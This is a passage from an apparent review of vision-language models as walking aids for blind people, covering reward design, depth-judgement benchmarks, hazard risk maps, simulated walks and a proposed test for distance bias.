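D is the share of word sequences in the reminder that are distinct. PPL, or perplexity, measures how improbable the wording is according to the model, which gives each of the N words a probability P(xᵢ). D cannot exceed 1 and PPL cannot fall below 1, so this reward never exceeds 0.5. With a perplexity of 10, it is at most 0.09. Stock phrases have lower perplexity than unusual ones, so the reward may slightly favour "a car on the left" over "a chain at knee height".

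The accuracy reward compares the reminder with the reference in two ways:

R_accuracy = CosSim + mta

CosSim is a text encoder's measure of how similar the two texts are in meaning. The other term, mean token accuracy (mta), is the share of tokens in the reminder that match the reference token in the same position.

When a model's output is matched to a reference word by word, by position, the order of the words affects the score. Suppose the reference is "car at eleven o'clock, sign at one o'clock" and leaves out a box at the walker's feet. A model produces the same words but adds "box ahead". Assuming each word is one token, 8 of the 10 words match if the addition comes at the end. If it comes at the start, where the walker needs it, every other word moves two places and none match. Matching by position would be useful if the references always put the nearest hazard first, because the model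 would then learn that order.

The keywords reward works much like the keyword density score:

R_keywords = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₛ f(s)

The reference has n keywords. For each keyword i, the inner sum covers its synonyms s, and f(s) is how often s occurs in the reminder. The formula has no term for distance, direction or danger. If f is a simple count, saying "car" three times scores the same as naming three different obstacles once each, although the fluency reward discourages some kinds of repetition.

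To see what each reward contributed, Li and colleagues left them out of training one at a time.

| Rewards used in training | ROUGE-L | GPT score |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Without simplicity | 0.345 | 0.469 |
| Without fluency | 0.382 | 0.447 |
| Without accuracy | 0.368 | 0.672 |
| Without keywords | 0.393 | 0.651 |

Removing the simplicity reward reduced the match with the references more than removing the accuracy reward did. ROUGE-L penalises surplus words, so this drop partly reflects longer outputs. Removing the keywords reward changed ROUGE-L least, but the table omits keyword density, the score it should affect most. The results don't show which objects the model dropped under each setting.

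Rewards can change what a model describes. Choudhary and colleagues credit GRPO, rather than the earlier fine-tuning, for the gains in navigational content in Smol-VL-BLV. They plan to add a reward for mentioning steps and other changes in level, along with a check for invented distances and false hazards. A reward for naming close objects would need a similar check, because a model could otherwise earn it by reporting obstacles that are not there. Other assistants, including *PAVE* (2026), use their own variants of GRPO.

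### An illustration with a box, a bicycle and a car

Suppose a reference reminder names a box 1.5 m away, a bicycle 6 m away and a car 15 m away. The three objects are the only keywords, and each counts once.

A reminder that mentions only the bicycle and the car receives 2/3 of the keywords reward, while one that mentions only the box receives 1/3, even though the walker will reach the box in 1.5 seconds. If these were the only two reminders in the group, GRPO would reinforce the one that omits the box.

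One alternative is to weight each keyword by 1/distance, which gives 0.667 for the box, 0.167 for the bicycle and 0.067 for the car. Dividing these weights by their total of 0.9 keeps the maximum at 1.

| Objects named | Equal weights | Weighted by 1/distance |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Bicycle and car | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Box and car | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Box and bicycle | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

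Naming all three objects always earns the highest keywords reward, so that reward alone gives no reason to leave out the box. The simplicity reward can make it better to name fewer. Suppose each object takes four words, as in "box at twelve o'clock", and the ideal length, L₀, is six words. Naming one or two objects loses 0.11, while naming all three loses 1.0. Naming two then scores best overall, and with equal weights any two score the same. If L₀ were ten words, naming all three would score best again. The best number of objects to name therefore depends on L₀, whose value is unpublished.

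Weighting by distance can underrate objects that are approaching fast. If the car were closing at 10 m/s, it would reach the walker in 1.5 seconds, as soon as the walker would reach the box. Time to contact would be a better basis for the weights, but WAD's reminders do not include it. No weighting helps if the reference omits the box, because the keywords come from the reference.

The example shows what the keywords reward permits, but it does not prove that the reward caused the failure in the night scene. The accuracy reward might have corrected the imbalance, and Yuan and colleagues had already reported poor prioritization in WalkVLM, which they trained without these rewards. A direct test would be to train the model once with equal weights and once with distance weights, then count how often each version omits the near hazard in the same frames.

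### A danger rating for the whole scene

The Environment Awareness Discriminator, a module between WalkVLM-LR's visual encoder and language model, determines when the system speaks. It reuses the encoder's output, so the system does not process each image twice.

The module examines features of the current frame and three earlier ones at several scales, passes them through transformer layers, and rates each frame's danger as low, medium or high. A high rating triggers the language model and a low one does not, but Li and colleagues do not specify what happens at the medium level. Removing the final layers that produce the rating cut the module's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.670 to 0.437. Removing the multi-scale part or the transformer layers reduced it only to 0.653 and 0.637, respectively.

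Li and colleagues trained the module on hand-labelled frames from 20 walking videos. Low-risk frames were the most common, so the team used a loss function that gives more weight to examples the module handles poorly. Twenty videos is a small sample of the streets, lighting and obstacles a walker might meet.

The rating applies to the whole scene and does not identify the dangerous object. In the illustration, the module could correctly rate the scene as high risk because of the box, but the language model could then name only the bicycle and the car. The walker would get a warning at the right time but still hit the box.

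WAD's danger labels have a similar limitation. A scene counts as low risk only if there are few people, the road is clear and there are no dangers within 15 steps, or about 10 m, so a hazard 1 m away is treated the same as one 10 m away. Yuan and colleagues also write that annotators judged danger by the amount of traffic and the smoothness of the surface. At least one label is inconsistent, as a clip of a stone bridge is rated medium danger in the paper and high danger on the project page.

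If a timing module learned when to trigger speech mainly from traffic and surface conditions, it would tend to do so in crowds but not on quiet, smooth paths. The walking aid could then fail to report a single bollard on an empty pavement because the language model would never receive the image.

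## Can the models tell which object is nearer? The chair photographs

A walking aid can put the nearest obstacle first only if its model can tell which obstacle is nearest. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), from Columbia University, New York University and the Politecnico di Milano, tested this ability in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*. They showed six VLMs photographs of two chairs at different distances and asked, "Which chair is closer to the viewpoint?" They asked it 100 times for each of eight photographs.

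The models are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The ways they failed still show what a test of distance judgement has to control for.

### Left, right and nearer

The researchers mirrored two of the scenes, which swaps the chairs' sides but leaves their distances unchanged. A model that judges distance should do equally well on both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the four commercial models.

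| Photograph | Nearer chair | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | left | 100 | 97 | 36 | 77 |
| Scene 1, mirrored | right | 100 | 61 | 77 | 12 |
| Scene 2 | right | 100 | 13 | 87 | 12 |
| Scene 2, mirrored | left | 99 | 81 | 47 | 30 |
| All eight photographs | | 100 | 78 | 67 | 57 |

GPT-4o made two mistakes in 800 answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 77% to 12% when the nearer chair in scene 1 moved from left to right. Li, Zheng and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT-4V tended to answer "left" and Gemini "right". They do not report a preference for the farther chair.

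However, their figures leave that possibility open. If a model ignored distance and chose only by side, it would gain on one version of a scene what it lost on the other, so its two scores would add up to about 100. Claude's add up to 89 for scene 1 but only 42 for scene 2. In scene 2 it was usually wrong whichever side the nearer chair was on, so it must often have picked the farther chair or given another wrong answer, such as calling the distances equal. One scene is far too little to show that Claude prefers distant objects, but side preference alone does not explain the result.

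The paper also contradicts itself. An appendix table lists Claude's four scores as 77, 29, 12 and 12, which would mean Claude had no side preference in scene 2. The text gives Gemini's scores with the nearer chair on the right as 72 and 53, which are LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral's scores. But Gemini's overall score of 67% matches the figures in the table above.

Image size also changed the results. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 150 by 200 pixels, Claude now did better on scene 1 with the nearer chair on the right, scoring 76% compared with 41% when it was on the left. On two other photographs, its scores fell from 99% and 100% to 3% and 5%. A side preference measured at one resolution may therefore not hold in a walking aid that uses another.

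Repeating a question does not always expose a mistake. In a separate counting test, Claude reported two chairs in a photograph of three, and four in a photograph of five, on all 100 runs. Even a correct answer can be useless to a blind person if it identifies the nearer chair by its colour instead of its side, as GPT-4o often did when the chairs had different colours.

### Guiding someone to a seat

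Li, Zheng and colleagues then gave five of the models, all except GPT-4V, a task closer to that of a walking aid. Each model had to guide a user to a vacant chair in a classroom or office, with bags, boxes and other objects around. The researchers used 13 cases with three requests each and ran every request ten times, for 390 outputs per model. Two graduate students with no other role in the project judged the destination, the route and the obstacle warnings. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

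| Model | Nearer chair correct (%) | Obstacles correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 82 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | 62 | 74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67 | 64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2 | 78 | 62 |

Models that did well on one test did not always do well on the other. Claude was the worst at choosing the nearer chair but almost the best on obstacles. GPT-4o hardly ever misjudged which chair was nearer, yet it failed on obstacles in about 62 of its 390 outputs. The two tests used different scenes, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o could have judged the distances correctly in those 62 cases.

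The obstacle score does not measure recall either, because one mark covers both missed and invented obstacles. In one published example, GPT-4o failed on obstacles because it warned of a "wet floor" sign that did not exist. Claude mentioned a bag on the floor in the same photograph and passed. Readers therefore cannot work out from the 84% how often GPT-4o missed an obstacle.

Claude's answer in that example also contained a distance error. It placed the chair about 8 feet (2.4 m) away, then told the user to walk about 8 steps, which is 5.6 m at 0.7 m per step. The annotators marked the route as correct, but a user who counted the steps would have walked into the furniture.

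### Depth questions on street photographs

*GuideDog* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested distance judgement outdoors. Its dataset has 22,084 pictures from YouTube walking videos filmed in 46 countries, with software-generated guidance for blind and low-vision people. Three sighted annotators checked and corrected 2,106 examples.

A companion test, GuideDogQA, has 383 questions about relative depth, based on 135 of the pictures. Each question marks two objects with boxes. The model is asked separately which is closer and which is farther, and it scores only if it gets both right. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that always picked the same box would score zero, so a side preference cannot inflate the score.

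| Model | Relative depth (%) | Object recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on GuideDog | 41.5 | 83.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 32.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.2 | 85.7 |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on the chair test but scored 67.1% on the street test, partly because the stricter street scoring required correct answers to both questions. If its errors on the two questions were independent, 67.1% would correspond to about 82% on each.

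Qwen2.5-VL usually identified the objects in the picture but did no better than chance at picking the nearer one. Fine-tuning on GuideDog's machine-written guidance nearly doubled its depth score, perhaps because that guidance often gives distances in steps. Many of the WAD reminders used to train WalkVLM-LR give no distance, so they would provide less training in judging it.

Fourteen people also rated the guidance the models wrote. Every model scored lower for its information about obstacles than for its description of the surroundings.

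GuideDog's format has its own weakness, because it describes the surroundings before the obstacles. The paper's sample description of a busy shopping street has 21 words and would take 8.4 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute. Its sample obstacle warning is about a sign post four steps (2.8 m) ahead. Someone who heard both in that order while walking at 1 m/s would reach the post before the warning began.

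### Newer models and the height cue

Newer models can usually tell which of two objects is nearer. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested several on 600 photographs from CV-Bench, a set of indoor and street scenes with two marked objects. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the closer object 98.2% of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7% and GPT-5.5 95.0%. Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, scored 95.8%, so good results on this test no longer require a large model. WalkVLM-LR's base model is smaller than Qwen3-VL-4B and two generations older.

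On level ground, a more distant object usually appears higher in a picture, and models seem to use height as a sign of distance. The farther object was the lower one in 88 of Dan's 600 photographs (15%), but these photographs accounted for 60% to 82% of the three commercial models' remaining errors. Calculated from the published gaps, accuracy on them was roughly 90% for Opus, 80% for GPT-5.5 and 77% for Gemini.

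In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) found the same reliance on height in open models. On another set of photographs, EmbSpatial-Bench, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3% when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower. Extra training did not reliably help. After fine-tuning on 2 million spatial examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 54.7% to 60.9% where the height cue was right, but fell from 32.6% to 24.0% where it was wrong. Its average score still rose because the cue is right in about four-fifths of that benchmark's depth questions.

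*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) offers evidence that height helps cause these answers. Its experiment flipped the internal codes for each image patch's height without changing the picture. Answers that had followed the height cue changed more often than the others, by 25 to 36 percentage points.

The height cue helps with obstacles on the ground, because a nearby box or bollard meets the ground low in the frame. But it could mislead a model about the branches and signs that canes and guide dogs also miss. From a level camera 1.3 m above the ground, a branch 1.7 m high and 2 m ahead appears about 11 degrees above the horizon, while the top of a car 1.5 m tall and 20 m away appears less than 1 degree above it. A model that relied on height alone would judge the branch to be farther away than the car.

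None of these studies tested that situation on a walking aid, but one of Dan's results suggests the best models might handle it. He used pedestals to make height misleading in 16 rendered scenes, and the three commercial models got 16, 16 and 15 right. He suggests that the errors in photographs may come from scenes where it is hard to see what the objects stand on. That would apply to a branch whose trunk is outside the picture.

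Apparent size can mislead models too. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven open models on rendered scenes and on photographs with measured depth. On the photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2% when size and height both pointed to the right answer, 77.5% when size was misleading and 75.0% when height was misleading. Size would be misleading if, for example, a distant car looked bigger than a low post nearby. Dan found no reliable effect of size on the three commercial models, so the problem may mainly affect the smaller open models that developers can fit on a phone.

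### Distances and consistency

A model can put objects in the right order of depth and still misjudge the distances between them. Dan asked models to map rendered scenes of coloured blocks as if from above. The commercial models mostly kept the blocks in the correct order of depth but squashed the scene from front to back. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5's maps kept 61% of the true depth relative to width, and Opus 5.5's kept 83%. If a walking aid's model did the same, it would place a box at 1.5 m and a bicycle at 6 m too close together, making the box stand out less as the more urgent hazard.

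Models can make large errors when estimating distances in metres. *DepthEvidence* (2026), a paper about a model built to measure depth, gives an example in which Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated that a stretch of road was 14.11 m away when it was 7.19 m away. In another, Gemini judged a pavement to be closer than a red car when the car was closer. These are single examples, printed next to correct answers from the paper's own model, so they are weak evidence of how often Gemini errs.

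*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether models get easy questions right every time. It gave 18 models 544 questions, chosen because at least one earlier model had got them wrong. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. The most common cause was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, at 31% of all wrong answers. The exam has no separate score for near and far.

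Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of all the questions correctly on a single try. On the spatial questions, some of which are text puzzles, Kelly and colleagues also required a model to answer each of four versions of a question correctly four times in a row. Opus did this for 55.8% of the groups of four versions, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for 90.1%. A walking aid must be similarly reliable, since it encounters the same kinds of obstacle again and again. Longer reasoning, which a walking aid has little time for, helped much less with vision than with text.

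### Answering a question and volunteering a warning

In all these depth tests, someone has already chosen the two objects. A walking aid has to find the post, decide that it matters and mention it without being asked. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark of safety hazards, treats judging a given hazard and finding one as different abilities. It tests the first with yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and the second with open questions.

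A general instruction to look for obstacles falls somewhere in between. Liu and colleagues give models such an instruction in VIABench, where even the best combined score was low. That score is low partly because of timing, so it can't be compared directly with the 95% or more that newer models score on marked pairs.

Asking the model directly what is in the path can help explain an omission like the one in WalkVLM-LR's night scene, but a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the information. Zou and Marttinen trained a simple classifier to predict which of two objects is nearer from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal data. In rendered scenes with misleading height, the classifier was right 99.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 42.8% of the time. In photographs the gap was much smaller, at 82.6% against 75.0%.

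A better test would ask a model whether the post or the car is nearer, and separately ask it for guidance on the same photograph. The chair study used different scenes for its two tasks. Kim, Park and colleagues collected both depth answers and written guidance for GuideDog, but they scored them separately, so their results do not show how often a model correctly identified the nearer object but left it out of its guidance.

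## Recognising hazards in street scenes: risk maps and simulated walks

A model has to detect nearby hazards as well as judge how far away they are. Two projects tested how well VLMs recognise hazards in street scenes when nobody has marked the objects beforehand. One asked models a fixed list of yes/no questions about photographs and turned the answers into risk maps. The other asked open questions about walks in a simulator.

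### Forty-four questions about a photograph

In *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision*, Valls, Tyrakowski and colleagues (2026) used visual question answering (VQA) to make maps that show people, before they set out, which parts of a route are risky. An earlier system by Morales, Gebregziabher and colleagues, in *VQA-driven Event Maps for Assistive Navigation for People with Low Vision*, mapped street features using pictures from smart glasses, but its test images all came from Barcelona. The 2026 dataset has 4,874 photographs from 89 cities, most of them from Mapillary, a street-level photo platform. Human annotators answered the same questions as the models.

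The questions come in three levels. Level 1 has eight, which ask about:

- stairs or changes in ground level
- a street crossing within about 10 m
- construction work
- any object in the walking path ahead that needs the walker's attention
- several pedestrians in the walking area
- a vehicle within 10 m of the path
- a wet, damaged or sloping surface
- a path that lies outside a pavement or pedestrian crossing

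A "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Level 2 has 27, such as whether a vehicle is a bicycle, car or motorcycle. Level 3 has nine questions that go into more detail, such as whether a vehicle in a crossing lane is moving.

The model may answer only yes or no, so the result does not depend on which objects it would mention in a description. It has to answer the question about obstacles even if a bus fills half the picture. A wrong "no" therefore means that the model did not recognise the obstacle or did not interpret the question as the annotators did.

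### From answers to a risk score

The score for a photograph combines the Level 1 hazards:

R = 1 − Π (1 − wᵢ yᵢ sᵢ)

For each hazard i, y is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, w is a fixed weight, and s is the severity. Because the formula multiplies the terms, each extra hazard raises the score but never pushes it above 1.

| Weight | Hazards |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | construction, surface, path outside a pavement or crossing |
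| 0.6 | crossings, stairs, obstacles |
| 0.3 | crowding, vehicles |

Severity starts at 0.5 and changes with the follow-up answers:

s = [0.5 + 0.5A] × (1 − M)

A rises towards 1 as the model confirms aggravating details, and M does the same for reassuring ones. A surface hazard with no confirmed details scores 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43. If the model confirms damaged paving and water or ice, the score rises to 0.78. Valls and colleagues call scores up to 0.3 "Safe", those below 0.65 "Low Risk", those below 0.85 "Moderate" and anything higher "High Risk".

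An obstacle in the path with no confirmed details scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which counts as "Safe". Even the most severe obstacle scores at most 0.6 on its own. One published example implies that an obstacle blocking half the path adds a hazard of about 0.45, which is "Low Risk". These labels would be poor advice for a person about to walk into a bollard, though they may suit someone comparing whole streets.

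The weights are higher for obstacles than for vehicles, unlike in the keywords reward used to train WalkVLM-LR. In a photograph with a car 8 m away and an obstacle in the path, and no confirmed details about either, the car contributes 0.15 and the obstacle 0.30. The combined score is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.405, which is labelled "Low Risk". If the model misses the obstacle, the score falls to 0.15 and the label changes to "Safe".

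The questions account for distance only through 10 m limits on crossings and vehicles. The obstacle question has no such limit, so a bin 1 m ahead and a bin 30 m ahead can produce the same answer and score. Two bins also count no more than one.

### Missed obstacles and false alarms

Valls and colleagues tested five models. The two best were Gemma-4, from Google, and Qwen-VL, a larger relative of WalkVLM-LR's base model. The table gives their recall and their specificity, the share of hazard-free photographs for which the model correctly answered "no".

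| Hazard | Share of photographs | Qwen-VL recall | Qwen-VL specificity | Gemma-4 recall | Gemma-4 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 81% | 0.533 | 0.701 | 0.781 | 0.463 |
| Surface | 13% | 0.498 | 0.939 | 0.633 | 0.845 |
| Stairs | 4% | 0.905 | 0.956 | 0.741 | 0.963 |
| Vehicles | 52% | 0.839 | 0.799 | 0.941 | 0.570 |
| Crowding | 34% | 0.900 | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.587 |

Obstacles were the hazard that both models missed most often. Qwen-VL missed them in 1,839 photographs and Gemma-4 in 864.

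Gemma-4 has higher recall than Qwen-VL but is barely better at telling photographs with obstacles from those without. It answered "yes" more often, so it caught more real obstacles but also gave false alarms in over half of the obstacle-free photographs. The average of recall and specificity is 0.617 for Qwen-VL and 0.622 for Gemma-4. Answering at random would give 0.5.

The usual summary score, F1, does not show this. Gemma-4 scores 0.818 on obstacles and Qwen-VL scores 0.664, but obstacles are so common in this dataset that a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.894.

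The better model for a walking aid depends on how often obstacles appear. In these photographs, Gemma-4 catches 975 more obstacles than Qwen-VL and raises about 223 more false alarms, which seems worthwhile. But if a walking aid needed to warn about an obstacle in only one frame out of ten, and the error rates stayed the same, Gemma-4 would catch about 25 more obstacles per 1,000 frames and raise about 214 more false alarms, or nearly nine for each extra obstacle caught. At two frames a second, 1,000 frames last just over eight minutes. A real system could suppress repeated alerts, but a walker who hears that many false alarms may stop listening.

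Both models recognised vehicles and crowds more reliably than obstacles. This resembles WalkVLM-LR's night scene, but there are simpler explanations for the difference. "Obstacle" is a less clear category than "vehicle" because it covers anything from a pole to a parked scooter. Whether an object needs the walker's attention is also subjective, and Valls and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations reflect the annotators' judgement.

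The results are not split by distance, so the low recall shows that the models missed obstacles, but not whether distance affected which ones they missed. With 500 near obstacles and 500 distant ones, a model that found 100 near ones and 433 distant ones would have a recall of 0.533. A model that found 433 near ones and 100 distant ones would have the same recall but be far safer to walk with.

### What reaches the map

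To make a map, Valls and colleagues divide streets into 40 m segments. Each segment gets the highest score of any photograph taken there, so one dangerous spot raises the rating of the whole segment.

They also measured how often the system rated a "Moderate" or "High Risk" place as "Safe" or "Low Risk". Per photograph, the rate was 29% with Qwen-VL and 31% with Gemma-4. Per segment, it fell to 21% and 23%, because another photograph nearby sometimes showed the hazard. An obstacle alone can never score above 0.6, so missing one never counts as an error on this measure.

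The maps cannot replace a live warning. Qwen-VL took 23.7 seconds per photograph on a powerful desktop graphics card. Someone walking at 1 m/s would cover nearly 24 m in that time. A stored map also goes out of date, so it may show a permanent bollard but will not show a van that parked on the pavement that morning.

Twenty people from the general public judged the model's risk ratings of 45 photographs and agreed with 73% of them. They saw the model's rating before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. Agreement was lowest, at 61%, for photographs the model rated "High Risk". Valls and colleagues write that people with low vision still need to evaluate the system.

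### Simulated walks with known distances

A simulator can supply the exact distances that the photographs lack. *mmWalk* used CARLA, a driving simulator, to record 120 walks with 62,167 frames. Each frame has all-round pictures from the height of a walker, a guide dog and a drone, along with depth data and object labels. The walks include night, fog and rain. A barrier blocks the way in 27 of them, and 11 have an obstacle at head height.

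The researchers sampled 7,570 frames and had GPT-4o write questions and answers about them. To help it with distances, they converted the depth data into a text list of objects with their clock positions and approximate distances. After filtering, 69,391 questions remained in nine categories:

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Easy | weather and action, existence, counting, attributes |
| Medium | spatial relations, description, comparison of views |
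| Hard | risk assessment, landmarks for navigation |

The spatial questions are about positions and distances, such as how far away an intersection is. The risk questions include whether the current situation is safe. In a published example, the answer is that the scene is high risk because of fog and a road crossing without lights.

GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's and marked them from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100:

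score = average of (mark − 1) / 4 × 100

They tested each model without examples (zero-shot), then tested five of the six again with three worked examples (3-shot). They fine-tuned the sixth, InternVL2.

| Model | Risk, zero-shot | Risk, 3-shot or fine-tuned | Spatial, zero-shot | Spatial, 3-shot or fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 54.30 | 54.33 | 21.59 | 21.36 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 28.47 | 47.58 | 24.71 | 13.94 |
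| Chameleon-7B | 28.19 | 27.89 | 7.45 | 13.32 |
| InternVL2-8B (fine-tuned) | 14.92 | 53.71 | 17.03 | 28.05 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.42 | 13.88 | 22.47 | 15.72 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 9.68 | 32.46 | 16.21 | 13.32 |

Fine-tuning raised InternVL2's risk score by nearly 39 points, but only to about the level that Janus-Pro reached with no extra training. LLaVA-OneVision gained 23 points from three examples, which are far too few to teach a model to recognise new hazards. As with fine-tuning on WAD, much of the improvement on risk probably came from learning what kind of answer was expected, which here meant answers like GPT-4o's.

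The spatial scores are low throughout. Fine-tuned InternVL2's score of 28.05 corresponds to an average mark of 2.1, and the marking instructions define a 2 as mostly wrong. Worked examples lowered the spatial scores of four of the five models that received them. The researchers suggest that Janus-Pro copied the examples instead of reasoning from the pictures. Copying could also explain the other declines, since a distance taken from an example will usually be wrong for a new scene. The models also had to estimate distances from ordinary colour pictures, whereas GPT-4o had the list of distances when it wrote the answers.

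Another language model marks the answers, but people who rated 3,575 of them ranked them in much the same way (average correlation 0.86). This comparison tests the marking more than the reference answers. To check the reference answers, the researchers examined 270 question-and-answer pairs by hand and rated the answers to the hard questions 4.62 out of 5 for correctness.

When the researchers removed the guide dog and drone pictures, leaving only the walker's view, the fine-tuned model's risk score fell from 53.71 to 49.63. Adding the dog's view back raised the score to 51.04, while adding the drone's instead left it at 49.19. The researchers point out that a drone can miss uneven ground and narrow passages, which a low camera captures better. Even the walker-only version used an all-round picture, so a real chest camera would show less.

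mmWalk has depth data for every frame, but its published results are not broken down by the distance of the hazard. The risk score rates the whole scene, so a model could correctly rate a foggy crossing as dangerous without reporting the box at the walker's feet. The spatial score covers landmarks such as bus stops as well as obstacles, and doesn't show whether a model's errors were larger for near or distant objects.

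### Transfer to real video

mmWalk tested whether training in a simulator helped with real scenes by running the fine-tuned InternVL2 on the outdoor part of the *EgoTextVQA* test (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The fine-tuned model scored 21.55%, compared with 18.5% for the original model given individual frames.

This is weak evidence about walking hazards. The outdoor videos are dashcam footage, chosen because they contain a lot of readable text. Typical questions ask for the licence plate of the car in front or the location of a dentist. Zhou and colleagues report that people answered only 43% of the questions correctly, largely because the text was hard to read.

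The category scores are harder to compare because the original model's scores were published only for video input. Compared with those scores, the fine-tuned model improved from 14.8% to 29.7% on description but fell from 15.8% to 11.8% on location. It also improved from 14.5% to 23.1% on "intention reasoning", the category closest to hazard recognition, which includes a question about what to be cautious of in the area. That is encouraging, but the category also contains other kinds of question, and all the questions are from a driver's point of view.

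### Moving one object and keeping the rest still

Another set of tests did sort results by distance, though for driving. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues asked nine small VLMs simple questions, such as whether any pedestrians were crossing the road. The team made the pictures in CARLA, as described in their dataset paper, *Descriptor* (2025). They placed a pedestrian at a set distance from a car's camera, took a picture, then replaced the pedestrian with one at another distance. The distances ranged from 5 to 50 m, and the rest of the scene stayed the same.

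On several types of question, including whether a pedestrian was crossing, most models became steadily less accurate with distance. If they generally missed near objects, they would have become more accurate instead. The pattern also suggests that some obstacles in the risk-map photographs were missed because they were far away. But small models sometimes failed at close range. The published failures, all within 20 m, include one involving a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

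One of the nine was Qwen2-VL-2B, the base model of WalkVLM-LR. It answered the pedestrian question correctly 61.4% of the time, averaged over all distances. When Theodoridis and colleagues changed the question to "Do you see any pedestrians currently crossing the road?", its accuracy fell by 27.8 points. It never reported a pedestrian on an empty simulated road under either wording, so all its errors were missed pedestrians.

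Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered "no" to the pedestrian question almost every time, but it was the best of the nine models at counting pedestrians in similar scenes. A different wording of the obstacle question might also have changed the recall considerably in the risk-map test.

These driving tests still can't detect the kind of distance bias that matters for a walking aid. The simulated road contained only the object in question, so there was nothing else for the model to mention instead. The shortest distance tested, 5 m, is also well beyond the 1.5 to 2 m at which most obstacle alerts in VIABench are due.

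### A test that would isolate distance bias

The same method would work for walking aids with one addition, a distant distractor that stays in place while the obstacle's distance changes. For example, with the camera at chest height, the simulator could place a post 1 m tall in the walking path at 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 m in turn. A car would stay 20 m away, slightly to one side so that the post never hides it.

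Each scene needs four versions: post and car, post alone, car alone, and neither. The last two show how often the model reports an obstacle that isn't there. For every picture, the model writes an ordinary reminder. In a separate session, it answers a direct question, asked in several wordings, about what is in the path. If it fails every wording, even with no car in view, it probably has trouble recognising the post.

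The important measurement is how much the car's presence reduces the chance that the reminder names the post. At each distance d:

drop(d) = share naming the post without the car − share naming it with the car

Here are some invented results.

| Distance to post | Named without the car | Named with the car | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 6 m | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

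This model recognises the post equally well at both distances when the post is alone. Adding the car makes the model omit the post from its reminder more often when the post is close, as distance bias would. If the drop were 40 points at both distances, the car would still be a dangerous distraction, but the post's distance would not explain the drop. If the model named the post only half the time even without the car, the main problem would be recognition.

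Theodoridis and colleagues used 180 scenes at each distance for their pedestrian question. With that many scenes, the standard error on the 30-point difference between the two drops would be about 6 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large.

Three other explanations need separate checks. First, the model may be biased towards cars at any distance. Replacing the post with a bulkier object, such as a skip, makes it possible to swap that object's position with the car's. If the reminder names the car both when it is near and when it is far, the model is biased towards cars. If the reminder names whichever object is farther away, the model is biased towards distant objects.

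Brightness is another possible cause, as in WalkVLM-LR's night scene. Running the test by day, at night with the car's headlights off, and at night with them on would separate the effect of brightness from that of distance. A drop that appeared only with the headlights on would suggest that visual salience is the cause.

The post also looks larger as it gets closer. To control for that, the simulator could make the post four times as tall and wide at 6 m as at 1.5 m, so that it fills about the same area of the picture at both distances. The base of the farther post would still appear higher in the frame. Models are known to use height in the frame as a sign of distance, so some runs should also vary the camera's tilt.

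A quicker but weaker check could use mmWalk's existing depth data and object labels, which identify the nearest object in the walker's path in each frame. Researchers could ask a walking aid for a reminder on each frame, then calculate recall separately for objects within 2 m, from 2 to 5 m, and beyond 5 m. This would show whether near hazards go unreported more often than distant ones, but not why, because the objects, lighting and background would differ from frame to frame.

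Researchers would need to confirm simulator results on a real street, using a movable post, a parked car and distances marked on the pavement, much as *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* did with chairs. Phone software can already estimate an obstacle's distance with an ordinary camera, as in *Real-Time Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation on Smartphones* (2026), so later trials could log distances during normal walks. Those trials should include imperfect pictures, because Liu and colleagues found in their work on VIABench that footage from visually impaired people is often partly blocked, badly exposed or rotated.

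## What blind users ask for and what current assistants give them

Benchmarks score models against labels that mostly come from sighted people or software. Studies with blind participants show which messages they want, how they use their current assistants, and which errors they notice. Most of the participants photographed something indoors and asked about it, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about walking.

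### Directions and distances instead of general warnings

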